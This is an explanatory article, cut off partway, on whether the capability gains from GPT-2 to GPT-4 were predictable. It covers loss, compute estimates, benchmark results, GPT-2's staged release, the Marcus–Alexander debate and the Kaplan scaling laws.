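# How predictable were the capability gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4?

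## The models and what can be predicted about them

GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are language models, programs that continue a piece of text, which OpenAI released between 2019 and 2023. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Each model took far more computation to train than the one before it, and did things that the earlier model did badly or not at all. Researchers still disagree about whether these gains followed a predictable curve or whether the larger models acquired new kinds of ability. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "predictable" and "new".

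### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make that token more probable. Training repeats this step across billions of tokens, without anyone labeling the text or explaining what a verb or a sum is.

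Loss is the measure of how badly the model does at this exercise. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The average over a large body of held-out text, meaning text that the developers kept out of training, is the model's cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Take two tokens:

- right token given a probability of 0.5: loss = −ln 0.5 = 0.69
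- right token given a probability of 0.1: loss = −ln 0.1 = 2.30

The average loss is 1.50. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 4.5, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among four or five equally likely tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared it with GPT-2 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet and was therefore unlikely to be in the training data. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 of 20.5, so the loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02. It is hard to tell from a difference of 0.56 what GPT-3 can do that GPT-2 could not, and much of the later dispute comes from this difficulty.

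Next-token training is only the first stage for the later models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the model is then trained to favour the kind they prefer. This post-training takes little computation compared with next-token training, but a forecast of next-token loss does not cover its effects.

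Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, to find out what a model can do. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, with four options each, so guessing at random scores 25% on average. A model's score depends on the scoring rule as well as the questions. On multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to each option. On questions with free answers, they used each dataset's usual scoring rule, which was sometimes exact match (full credit or none) and sometimes a measure of overlap with a reference answer that gives partial credit.

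### Size and training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the parameters costs about twice as much again, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the growth of AI), and that makes six. For GPT-3 the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) has 3.14 × 10²³. Papers of the period also use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day,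 or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP; GPT-3 took about 3,600 of them.

GPT-3 is the only one of the four for which OpenAI published all of these numbers. For GPT-2, it did not publish the number of training tokens. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks that larger models do worse at, infers 28 billion from a comparison with GPT-3's training data, which implies about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, calculated that OpenAI had gone through its collection of web pages, WebText, about 42 times, though he calls the numbers shaky. WebText held something like 10 billion tokens, so 42 passes would come to around 400 billion. If the largest GPT-2 model was trained on that many, its training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, some fifteen times the lower estimate.

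GPT-3.5 is a family of models, one of which became the basis of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's database table *Compute-intensive models* lists its training compute as 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and marks the entry "speculative". OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimates the compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the estimate low-precision. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

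| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019; largest version November 2019 | 1.5 billion (disclosed) | 28 billion to about 400 billion (estimates) | 2.5 × 10²⁰ to about 4 × 10²¹ (estimates) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion (disclosed) | 300 billion (disclosed) | 3.14 × 10²³ (disclosed) |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, with ChatGPT | possibly 175 billion (unconfirmed) | unknown | 2.6 × 10²⁴ (estimate, speculative) |
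| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed) | about 13 trillion (second-hand reports) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI; 90% interval 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵) |

From these figures, compute grew about 8-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and about 8-fold again to GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, or between 26 and 140 times at the ends of the interval. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is much less certain. It was about 80-fold on the higher estimate for GPT-2 and more than 1,200-fold on the lower one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the historical increase at around 100-fold for each whole-number generation, which agrees better with the higher estimate. On any graph of ability against compute that begins with GPT-2, the compute value of the first point could be off by more than a factor of ten in either direction, so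 the slope over the first step is somewhat suspect.

Parameter counts are an even worse measure. If GPT-4 had used all of its 1.8 trillion parameters on each of 13 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost seven times Epoch AI's estimate. The figures are consistent if each token passed through only about 270 billion of the parameters. That is possible in a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The leading models also shrank for a time after GPT-4. Erdil guesses that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had about 200 billion parameters.

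The four models also differ in more than scale, since OpenAI changed the training data between generations and added post-training. The eight models in the GPT-3 paper allow a cleaner comparison. They range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources. The largest took about 1,400 times as much compute to train as the smallest. Much of what researchers know about the effect of scale alone comes from families of models like this one.

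### Loss, scores and uses

Forecasters can try to predict a future model's loss, its score on a specific benchmark, or the uses people will find for it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) argued that large models' loss is highly predictable but their benchmark scores and uses are highly unpredictable.

Loss is the easiest thing to predict. A developer trains a series of small models, plots their loss against compute on logarithmic scales, finds that the points lie close to a straight line, and extends the line. The fitted formulas are called scaling laws. Ganguli and colleagues say these laws have shifted the industry from trial and error towards engineering, in which a company can work out what a given improvement in loss will cost before paying for it.

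Benchmark scores can jump even when the loss falls smoothly. In the GPT-3 family, every model below 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%, while the loss fell smoothly over the same range. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average of a season. The two patterns are compatible because loss is an average over all the text, and most of the text has nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in 100,000 of the held-out text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model gives those answers a probability of 80% instead of 1%. The loss on each answer falls by ln 80, or about 4.4, but the average loss falls by only 0.00004, too little to notice on a graph.

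There is often no curve for forecasting how a model can be used, because forecasting a score requires a test and people do not write tests for uses they have not thought of. The game AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could steer it to any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues tried language models as recommendation systems and were surprised to find that larger models did the job better, with very little adaptation. They also asked models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should use a language model for this, and chose the case to show how a harmful ability can be present without anyone having looked for it.

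### Forecasts and smooth curves

A forecast in the strict sense gives a value for a named quantity before the result is known. OpenAI claims to have done this for GPT-4. Its staff predicted the final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute and no partial results from the GPT-4 run. They also registered predictions for a set of programming problems before training ended. OpenAI published the predictions and the results in the same document, so outsiders have to rely on its statement that the predictions came first.

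A smooth curve fitted after all the models exist is weaker evidence of predictability than a forecast made in advance. Brown and colleagues observed that accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, "grows smoothly with model size", which suggests that a forecast might have worked. But someone who already has the results can choose the tasks, the scoring method, the horizontal axis and the family of curves, and a curve with three free constants can pass close to many arrangements of eight points. A better check is to hide the largest model and predict its score from the others. On three-digit addition, the scores of the GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters form a nearly flat line close to zero. Extending that line to 175 billion parameters gives a forecast near zero, but the actual score was 80%.

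GPT-3's loss falls between the two cases. OpenAI researchers had published a scaling law a few months before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and the new models followed the extrapolated law over two further orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. Anyone could have estimated the loss in advance from the published formula, so this is much closer to a forecast than a curve fitted afterwards would be.

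### Senses of "qualitatively new"

When people say that a model brought something qualitatively new, they may mean that a score rose from the level of chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* uses this idea to define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. In DeepMind's Gopher family of models, for example, every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. But the second-largest Gopher model had 7.1 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as the largest, so we cannot tell from these results whether the score jumped or climbed steadily in between.

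An ability can also seem new because nobody had thought to test for it. It may have been growing over several generations of models, as with the ability to make passable recommendations. Researchers can therefore be surprised by an ability even if the models did not change suddenly.

The novelty may instead lie in how people use the model. Before GPT-3, the usual way to get good results on a language task was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. GPT-3's users could instead use few-shot prompting, which means putting solved examples into the input, typically between 10 and 100 in OpenAI's tests, without changing the model's parameters.

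As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI had already tried specifying tasks through the input with GPT-2, which did poorly, scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. GPT-3 with examples in its input reached 29.9%, still below the 36.6% of a fine-tuned model that likewise answered from memory. The idea behind few-shot prompting was therefore at least a year old when GPT-3 appeared, and it did not beat the older method on this benchmark, but people could now get usable answers on many tasks without training anything. On three-digit addition, by contrast, the score rose abruptly from almost nothing, but the task was one that anyone could have written down in 2019.

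## GPT-2 (2019): the results and the reaction

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT (2018), but about thirteen times as many parameters. The best language systems of the time were fine-tuned for each task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) tested whether GPT-2 could do the same tasks without fine-tuning, just by continuing a suitable piece of text.

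### Tasks without task-specific training

Web pages contain many examples of people doing tasks. A news article quotes a politician in French and then gives the English, and a model that predicts the English words well must in some sense be translating. Radford and colleagues described a translation program as estimating p(output | input), the probability of a translation given a sentence, while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task). Text can express all three, for example as an instruction to translate into French, followed by the English text and then the French text. The loss on the French text is part of the ordinary next-token loss, so a model with the lowest possible loss on all text would also have the lowest possible loss on translation.

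Nobody knew whether training could get close enough to that ideal to matter. The researchers speculated that a language model with enough capacity would begin to learn tasks in this way. This loose forecast did not specify how large the model would have to be, which tasks it would learn or how well it would perform them.

For training data, OpenAI collected the pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three "karma" (roughly, net upvotes), an easily obtained sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. After OpenAI removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, this collection, WebText, held about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI trained four models on it, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters, and named the largest GPT-2.

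GPT-2's strongest results were in language modelling. It beat the published record on seven of eight datasets, even though only the competing models had been trained on those datasets.

| Test | 117M | 345M | 762M | GPT-2 (1.5B) | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy (%) | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 | 59.23 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns (%) | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 | 85.7 |
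| Penn Treebank, perplexity (lower is better) | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 | 46.54 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 | 18.3 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 | 21.8 |

The failure was on One Billion Word, whose makers had shuffled its sentences, so earlier sentences don't help a model predict later ones. In LAMBADA, by contrast, a model must predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 first scored 52.66%. Most of its wrong answers were sensible next words that did not end the sentence. When the researchers filtered out very common words, the same model scored 63.24%, a gain of more than ten points from a change in procedure.

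GPT-2 also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun in a sentence refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. The test has only 273 questions.

On the tasks for which people build dedicated systems the results ranged from respectable to nearly useless:

- Reading comprehension was the best of them. On CoQA, a set of conversations about a document, GPT-2 got 55 F1 (a measure of word overlap with the right answer, out of 100). It equalled or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. People get 89, and the best trained system was close to that. Some of GPT-2's success came from crude rules of thumb, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document.
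- For summaries, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. It averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, another overlap measure. Three sentences picked at random from the article got 21.0, and the first three sentences 31.6. Without the "TL;DR:" hint GPT-2 fell to 15.0, so the hint clearly did something.
- Translation from English to French scored 5 BLEU (overlap with a reference translation, out of 100), slightly worse than swapping words one by one with a bilingual word list. French to English got 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had likewise learned without paired translations.
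- On Natural Questions, GPT-2 gave the exact answer to 4.1% of factual questions, while systems that could look things up got 30 to 50%. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14.

The translation and question-answering tests already used few-shot prompting. The French translation was poor, but it surprised the researchers because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French left, about a five-hundredth of what translation research normally used.

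Memorised test questions explain little of this. When the researchers dropped every LAMBADA passage that shared a run of eight words with WebText, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. They still described the model's performance without task-specific training as far from usable in practice.

### Extrapolating from four models

Radford and colleagues plotted scores against model size for reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering. Their abstract says that performance improves log-linearly, which would mean a constant gain for every doubling of the parameters. The LAMBADA results did not quite fit this pattern, because accuracy rose by 6.1 points per doubling between the two smallest models, then by 4.1, then by 3.1.

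The other clue was that GPT-2 underfit WebText, its training data. A model that has begun to memorise its training text does better on that text than on text it has never seen. GPT-2 did about equally well on both, the two scores improved together as the models grew, and the score on unseen text was still improving when training stopped. There was therefore more to learn from WebText, and a larger model or a longer training run would very probably reach a lower loss. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), concluded that task scores would also rise with more compute and data, since the tasks are a subset of language modelling.

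How much they would rise was harder to predict. A reader in 2019 could have extrapolated from GPT-2 to a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, which is 6.8 doublings larger. On the Penn Treebank, the step up to GPT-2 had lowered the loss by about 0.12 per doubling. At that rate, the larger model's perplexity would be 16. GPT-3's was 20.5, so the guess would have been somewhat too optimistic but not absurd.

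The same extrapolation works poorly on Natural Questions. The smallest GPT-2 model answered about 0.8% of the questions correctly and the largest 4.1%. A straight line through those two points reaches 10% at 175 billion parameters on a linear vertical axis and 87% on a logarithmic one. GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples in its input. It was also trained on different data, so its score is not a clean test of either projection, but the 2019 results gave no reason to prefer one axis over the other. Even for loss, OpenAI did not publish a scaling law until January 2020.

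### The staged release

OpenAI published the paper but released only the smallest of the four models. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the technology to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as misleading news, impersonations, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to give the field some time to discuss what it should publish.

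OpenAI hand-picked the samples in its announcement. About half of the model's attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, by OpenAI's estimate, but it could do poorly on technical subjects. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The most famous sample was a news story about the discovery of talking unicorns. Sarah Constantin, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), went through it line by line and found that the animals are named for their one distinctive horn but have four horns in the next sentence. They also descend from a human and a unicorn. A reader who skims can easily miss these errors, so fluent samples are poor evidence of what a model can do.

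According to the Guardian's headline, GPT-2's creators said it "may be too dangerous to release", which was much stronger than the announcement's wording. The Verge's *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019) emphasized the model's range more. Some researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing it. Other groups followed OpenAI's example by withholding models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Hugging Face held back a large conversational model based on GPT-2, and the makers of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, kept its large versions private.

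OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter model in May, saying that many others could by then train something similar, and released the next size up in August. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own replication of the full model, which they said had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original on 5 November 2019. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

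The fears raised in February were predictions about how people would use models like GPT-2, and nine months later they had not come true for GPT-2 itself. The February announcement also listed expected benefits of such systems, such as writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents. Those were good guesses, although GPT-2 was too weak to be much use as either.

### Two readings of GPT-2

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the optimistic reading in "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", published in February 2019. He was more impressed by the skills nobody had set out to build than by the quality of the prose. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict text, and it had also learned to translate and summarise, though badly. Alexander did not think that GPT-2 was generally intelligent, but he thought it should worry anyone who believed that general AI had nothing to do with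 current research or could not come about by accident.

A machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was still only a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander answered that people do the same thing but blend more finely. Someone who writes a fantasy battle has read others, formed a general idea of what such scenes are like, and built a new one from it. He had already argued in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) that a good part of what the brain does is prediction, which is why most people complete "Luke, I am your ___" before they notice there was a question. If he is right, GPT-2 and the brain differ in degree, and a larger model should improve at existing skills and pick up new ones that nobody planned.

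Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, took the other side early in 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's view that the mind starts out more or less blank and learns everything from experience. The model had no built-in grammar and no built-in notion of objects, space or time, only 40 gigabytes of text. Marcus readily granted that it was fluent, kept to a topic and coped well with typing errors. Then he gave it the beginnings of some simple sentences to complete:

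- Two trophies on a table and then another made five trophies.
- Four plates with one cookie on each made 24 cookies.
- Someone who drinks hydrochloric acid by the bottle "will probably get sick of it fast".
- People who grew up in Athens and Rome spoke Greek and Italian, but a person from Mykonos spoke Creole and one from Hamburg spoke English.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had dismissed the number errors as a quirk of a network that wasn't specifically trained on numbers. So Marcus added prompts about places, causes and people, and GPT-2 failed many of those too. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark that Marcus made.

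Marcus's explanation was that predicting words is only part of understanding them. GPT-2 nearly always completed "I speak fluent" with the name of a language, but often the wrong one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that people constantly meet words they did not predict and understand them perfectly well, because they keep track of who did what to whom. He concluded that the blank-slate experiment had so far failed, despite enormous amounts of data and computation, and that it was time to invest in different approaches. This implies that a larger model of the same kind would keep failing at the same kinds of problem, though he did not say which of his prompts it would fail, or how often.

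### Marcus's prompts on later models

In June 2022, Alexander gave the latest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He used the results as evidence in *My Bet*, a post that came out of an argument with a reader about image generators, which he thought would soon stop muddling complicated requests. The bet was about images, and in 2025 he announced that he had won it.

Five of the answers were plainly right: three trophies, four cookies, death from the acid, Greek for Mykonos and German for Hamburg. Two were arguable. In one, the new model still made a person from Trenton, New Jersey, fluent in Spanish, but Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely boast of being fluent in English. Two were wrong, including one that put keys left in a pub in the speaker's purse. Alexander then took six prompts from a later essay by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, all of which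 the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the new version 4.5 out of 6.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he could not have noticed any question on which the newer model had got worse. When Davis ran the full set of questions from their essay on both versions of GPT-3, he found a much smaller improvement, and the newer version did worse on some questions.

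Davis's objection is serious because these models generate words partly at random. A model that gets every question right half the time will, on a second try, get half of its earlier failures right without having changed. Chance probably does not explain the results on the GPT-2 prompts. If GPT-2's true success rate was near the 20.6% on Marcus's benchmark, it would have answered about two of the nine correctly on a second try, not five to seven. Chance could account for much more of the 4.5 out of 6, since GPT-3 was a better model to begin with. Marcus and Davis had also selected their questions. They wrote them to be hard and discarded those that a game running on GPT-3 had answered sensibly.

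The newer version also differed in more than scale. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which had extra training on human feedback, and he suspected that OpenAI might have added some of his examples to the training data. To guard against this, Alexander had tried a similar question alongside each original, and the model got the similar ones right too.

Marcus still saw "zero qualitative change", because the models had no working picture of the physical and social world, and he expected the same of GPT-4. Alexander replied in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that if GPT-2 could solve 20% of all the reasoning problems one might put to a person, and GPT-3 40%, he did not see how anyone could rule out a later model that solved them all. Those percentages were hypothetical, and two points are consistent with a curve that levels off. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who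 got 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a model of the world. Alexander was close to 50-50 on whether scale alone could produce a model of the world, but he gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems.

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, the post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that the model had solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. The test again covered only old failures, and by then some of the questions had been on the internet for more than two years.

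## Scaling laws before GPT-3

More than a year before GPT-2, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* covers translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each problem, the team cut a large training set into pieces, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model they could train on each piece. This took roughly 50 years of processor time.

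On all four problems the error followed a power law,

error = a × m^(−β),

where m is the amount of training data and a and β are constants. The exponent β determines how quickly more data helps. Most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were much smaller. The last column below follows from the exponents, if the power law continues that far.

| Problem | Measure of error | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
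|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Images misclassified | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Tokens wrong | 0.128 (projected) | 225 times |
| Language modelling, by character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, by word | Loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

Language models improved predictably but very slowly as their training datasets grew. Hestness and colleagues compared networks of different depths and types. The better networks had lower error at every dataset size, but all of them improved with more data at almost the same rate. They found nothing that changed the exponent, which determines this rate.

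The power law also did not hold at every dataset size. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did little better than guessing, so anyone testing only small datasets would have seen almost no progress to extrapolate. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to flatten eventually as datasets grew, because some examples are ambiguous or mislabelled.

These laws described how performance changed with the amount of training data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that they did not predict how well a model of a given size would perform.

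### The three laws of January 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues extended this work to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Most of them worked at OpenAI, and several had worked on GPT-2. They trained models on WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset with about 23 billion tokens, and set aside 660 million tokens to measure the loss.

The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, because excluding them put models of different depths on a single curve. The training data ranged from 22 million tokens to the full dataset, and the networks also varied in shape. Shape had little effect on performance, and a wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

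They fitted three formulas for the loss L, each for a case in which only one resource is scarce:

- **Parameters** (N), with plenty of data and training until the loss stops improving: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- **Data** (D, in tokens), with a large model and training that stops before it overfits: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- **Compute** (C, in petaflop/s-days), with the best model size for the budget: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

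The large constants are the values at which each formula gives a loss of exactly 1. They depend on how the text is divided into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more for extrapolation. Taking logarithms of the compute law gives

log L = 0.050 × log(3.1 × 10⁸) − 0.050 × log C,

which is a straight line with a slope of −0.050 if both axes are logarithmic. On such axes equal distances represent equal ratios, so every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor: 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 at 1 petaflop/s-day, 2.11 at 100 and 1.68 at 10,000. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.55 and the second by 0.43. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The same curve can therefore look like steady progress on logarithmic axes and like sharply diminishing returns on ordinary ones.

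The parameter law held over six orders of magnitude and the compute law over eight. That is a lot of evidence for a straight line, and GPT-3's loss later stayed close to its extension. But the line cannot go on forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the more general form

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where L∞ is the floor, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Only the part of the loss above the floor follows a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues left the floor out because they saw no sign of the curve flattening. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that this can make an exponent look less than half as large as it is.

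Including a floor changes the predicted loss little near the data and more further away. If the floor is 1.0 and the other two constants are set so that the new curve agrees with the OpenAI compute law at 1 and 100 petaflop/s-days, the exponent becomes 0.087 instead of 0.050. At 10 petaflop/s-days the curves differ by 0.01, less than the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs with different random starting points. At a million petaflop/s-days the original law gives a loss of 1.33 and the curve with a floor gives 1.50. OpenAI included a floor when it predicted GPT-4's loss.

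### How to spend more compute

In practice a developer has to choose both the model's size and the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws into one formula:

L = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

Their fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The two terms inside the brackets are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.31. From there:

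- ten times the data lowers it to 2.26
- ten times the parameters lowers it to 2.09
- ten times both lowers it to 1.92
- an infinitely large model on the original data would reach 2.00.

At this point the model's size is the main constraint, but a larger model soon runs short of data.

To find the best use of a fixed compute budget, the researchers fitted a separate formula for loss against model size and number of training steps. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model about 29 times larger on about 3.5 times as much data. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Larger models learned more from each token, so it was better to train a very large model and stop while the loss was still about 10% above the level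 it would eventually have reached. The exact size was not critical, since a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

DeepMind's Chinchilla study revised this advice in 2022 in favour of more data. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy by changing whether they counted embedding parameters. A fit can therefore predict loss well and still be a poor guide to lowering it.

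Kaplan and colleagues also found that their scaling laws must eventually contradict each other. If data grows with compute (C) as slowly as they recommended, the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03) under the data law, but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^(−0.05). Past some point, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data law. They estimated that point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though small changes in the exponents could move these figures tenfold either way.

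At least one of the laws had to fail by the point where they crossed. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" speculated that a model at that point might have learned all the reliable information in text, in which case the lowest achievable loss would be roughly 1.7 nats per token.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but it was not far off in compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days in 2020, and GPT-4 later took about 240,000 on Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4's training run does not cleanly test the paper's speculation about the crossing, because the crossing depends on the old advice about data.

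### What the laws leave out

All three laws describe average loss on text like WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users liked. The trend also held when Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and general web pages. Loss on these texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in parallel with loss on WebText2.

The laws also depend on a fixed training recipe. LSTMs, an older type of network, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, so a forecast for transformers does not apply to LSTMs. Even the transformer recipe could not be scaled up unchanged. The researchers' rule of thumb for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, gives a rate of zero at about 12 billion parameters. Anyone training a larger model would have to find new settings, without knowing whether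 the loss would still follow the predicted trend.

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why their scaling laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, did not measure how loss related to performance on individual tasks such as translation, arithmetic or question answering, and said this needed study. This was its most important omission for anyone trying to predict what GPT-3 would be able to do. The paper had the best evidence at the time that loss improved smoothly, but it warned that this might hide what looked like sudden changes in ability. It compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth in total without giving any hint of which technologies are behind it.

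### A smooth average over sudden changes

A rare skill barely affects the average loss, so it can appear abruptly while the loss follows an exact power law. Suppose that predicting each token in a language takes exactly one skill, out of a very large number. A model that has the skill gives the right token a probability of 82%, for a loss of 0.2. A model that lacks it gives 1.5%, for a loss of 4.2. Larger models have more skills, and every model learns the more common ones first. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in the number of skills a model has halves the share of tokens for which it lacks the skill.

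| Skills learned | Tokens with a missing skill | Average loss | Probability of the right answer on skill 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2.20 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 25% | 1.20 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 12.5% | 0.70 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 6.25% | 0.45 | 82% |

The part of the average loss above the 0.20 floor halves at each step, which is a power law. The first two models lack skill 500, which might be adding three-digit numbers, but the third performs it almost perfectly. Learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.0004. A forecaster who knew the loss formula could therefore predict the average loss of 0.70 in the third row without knowing that this model had learned the skill.

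The sudden change in skill 500 is an assumption of the example. The average would have looked much the same if that skill had improved gradually over all four models, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence for either sudden or gradual improvement in a single skill.

### Why loss might follow a power law

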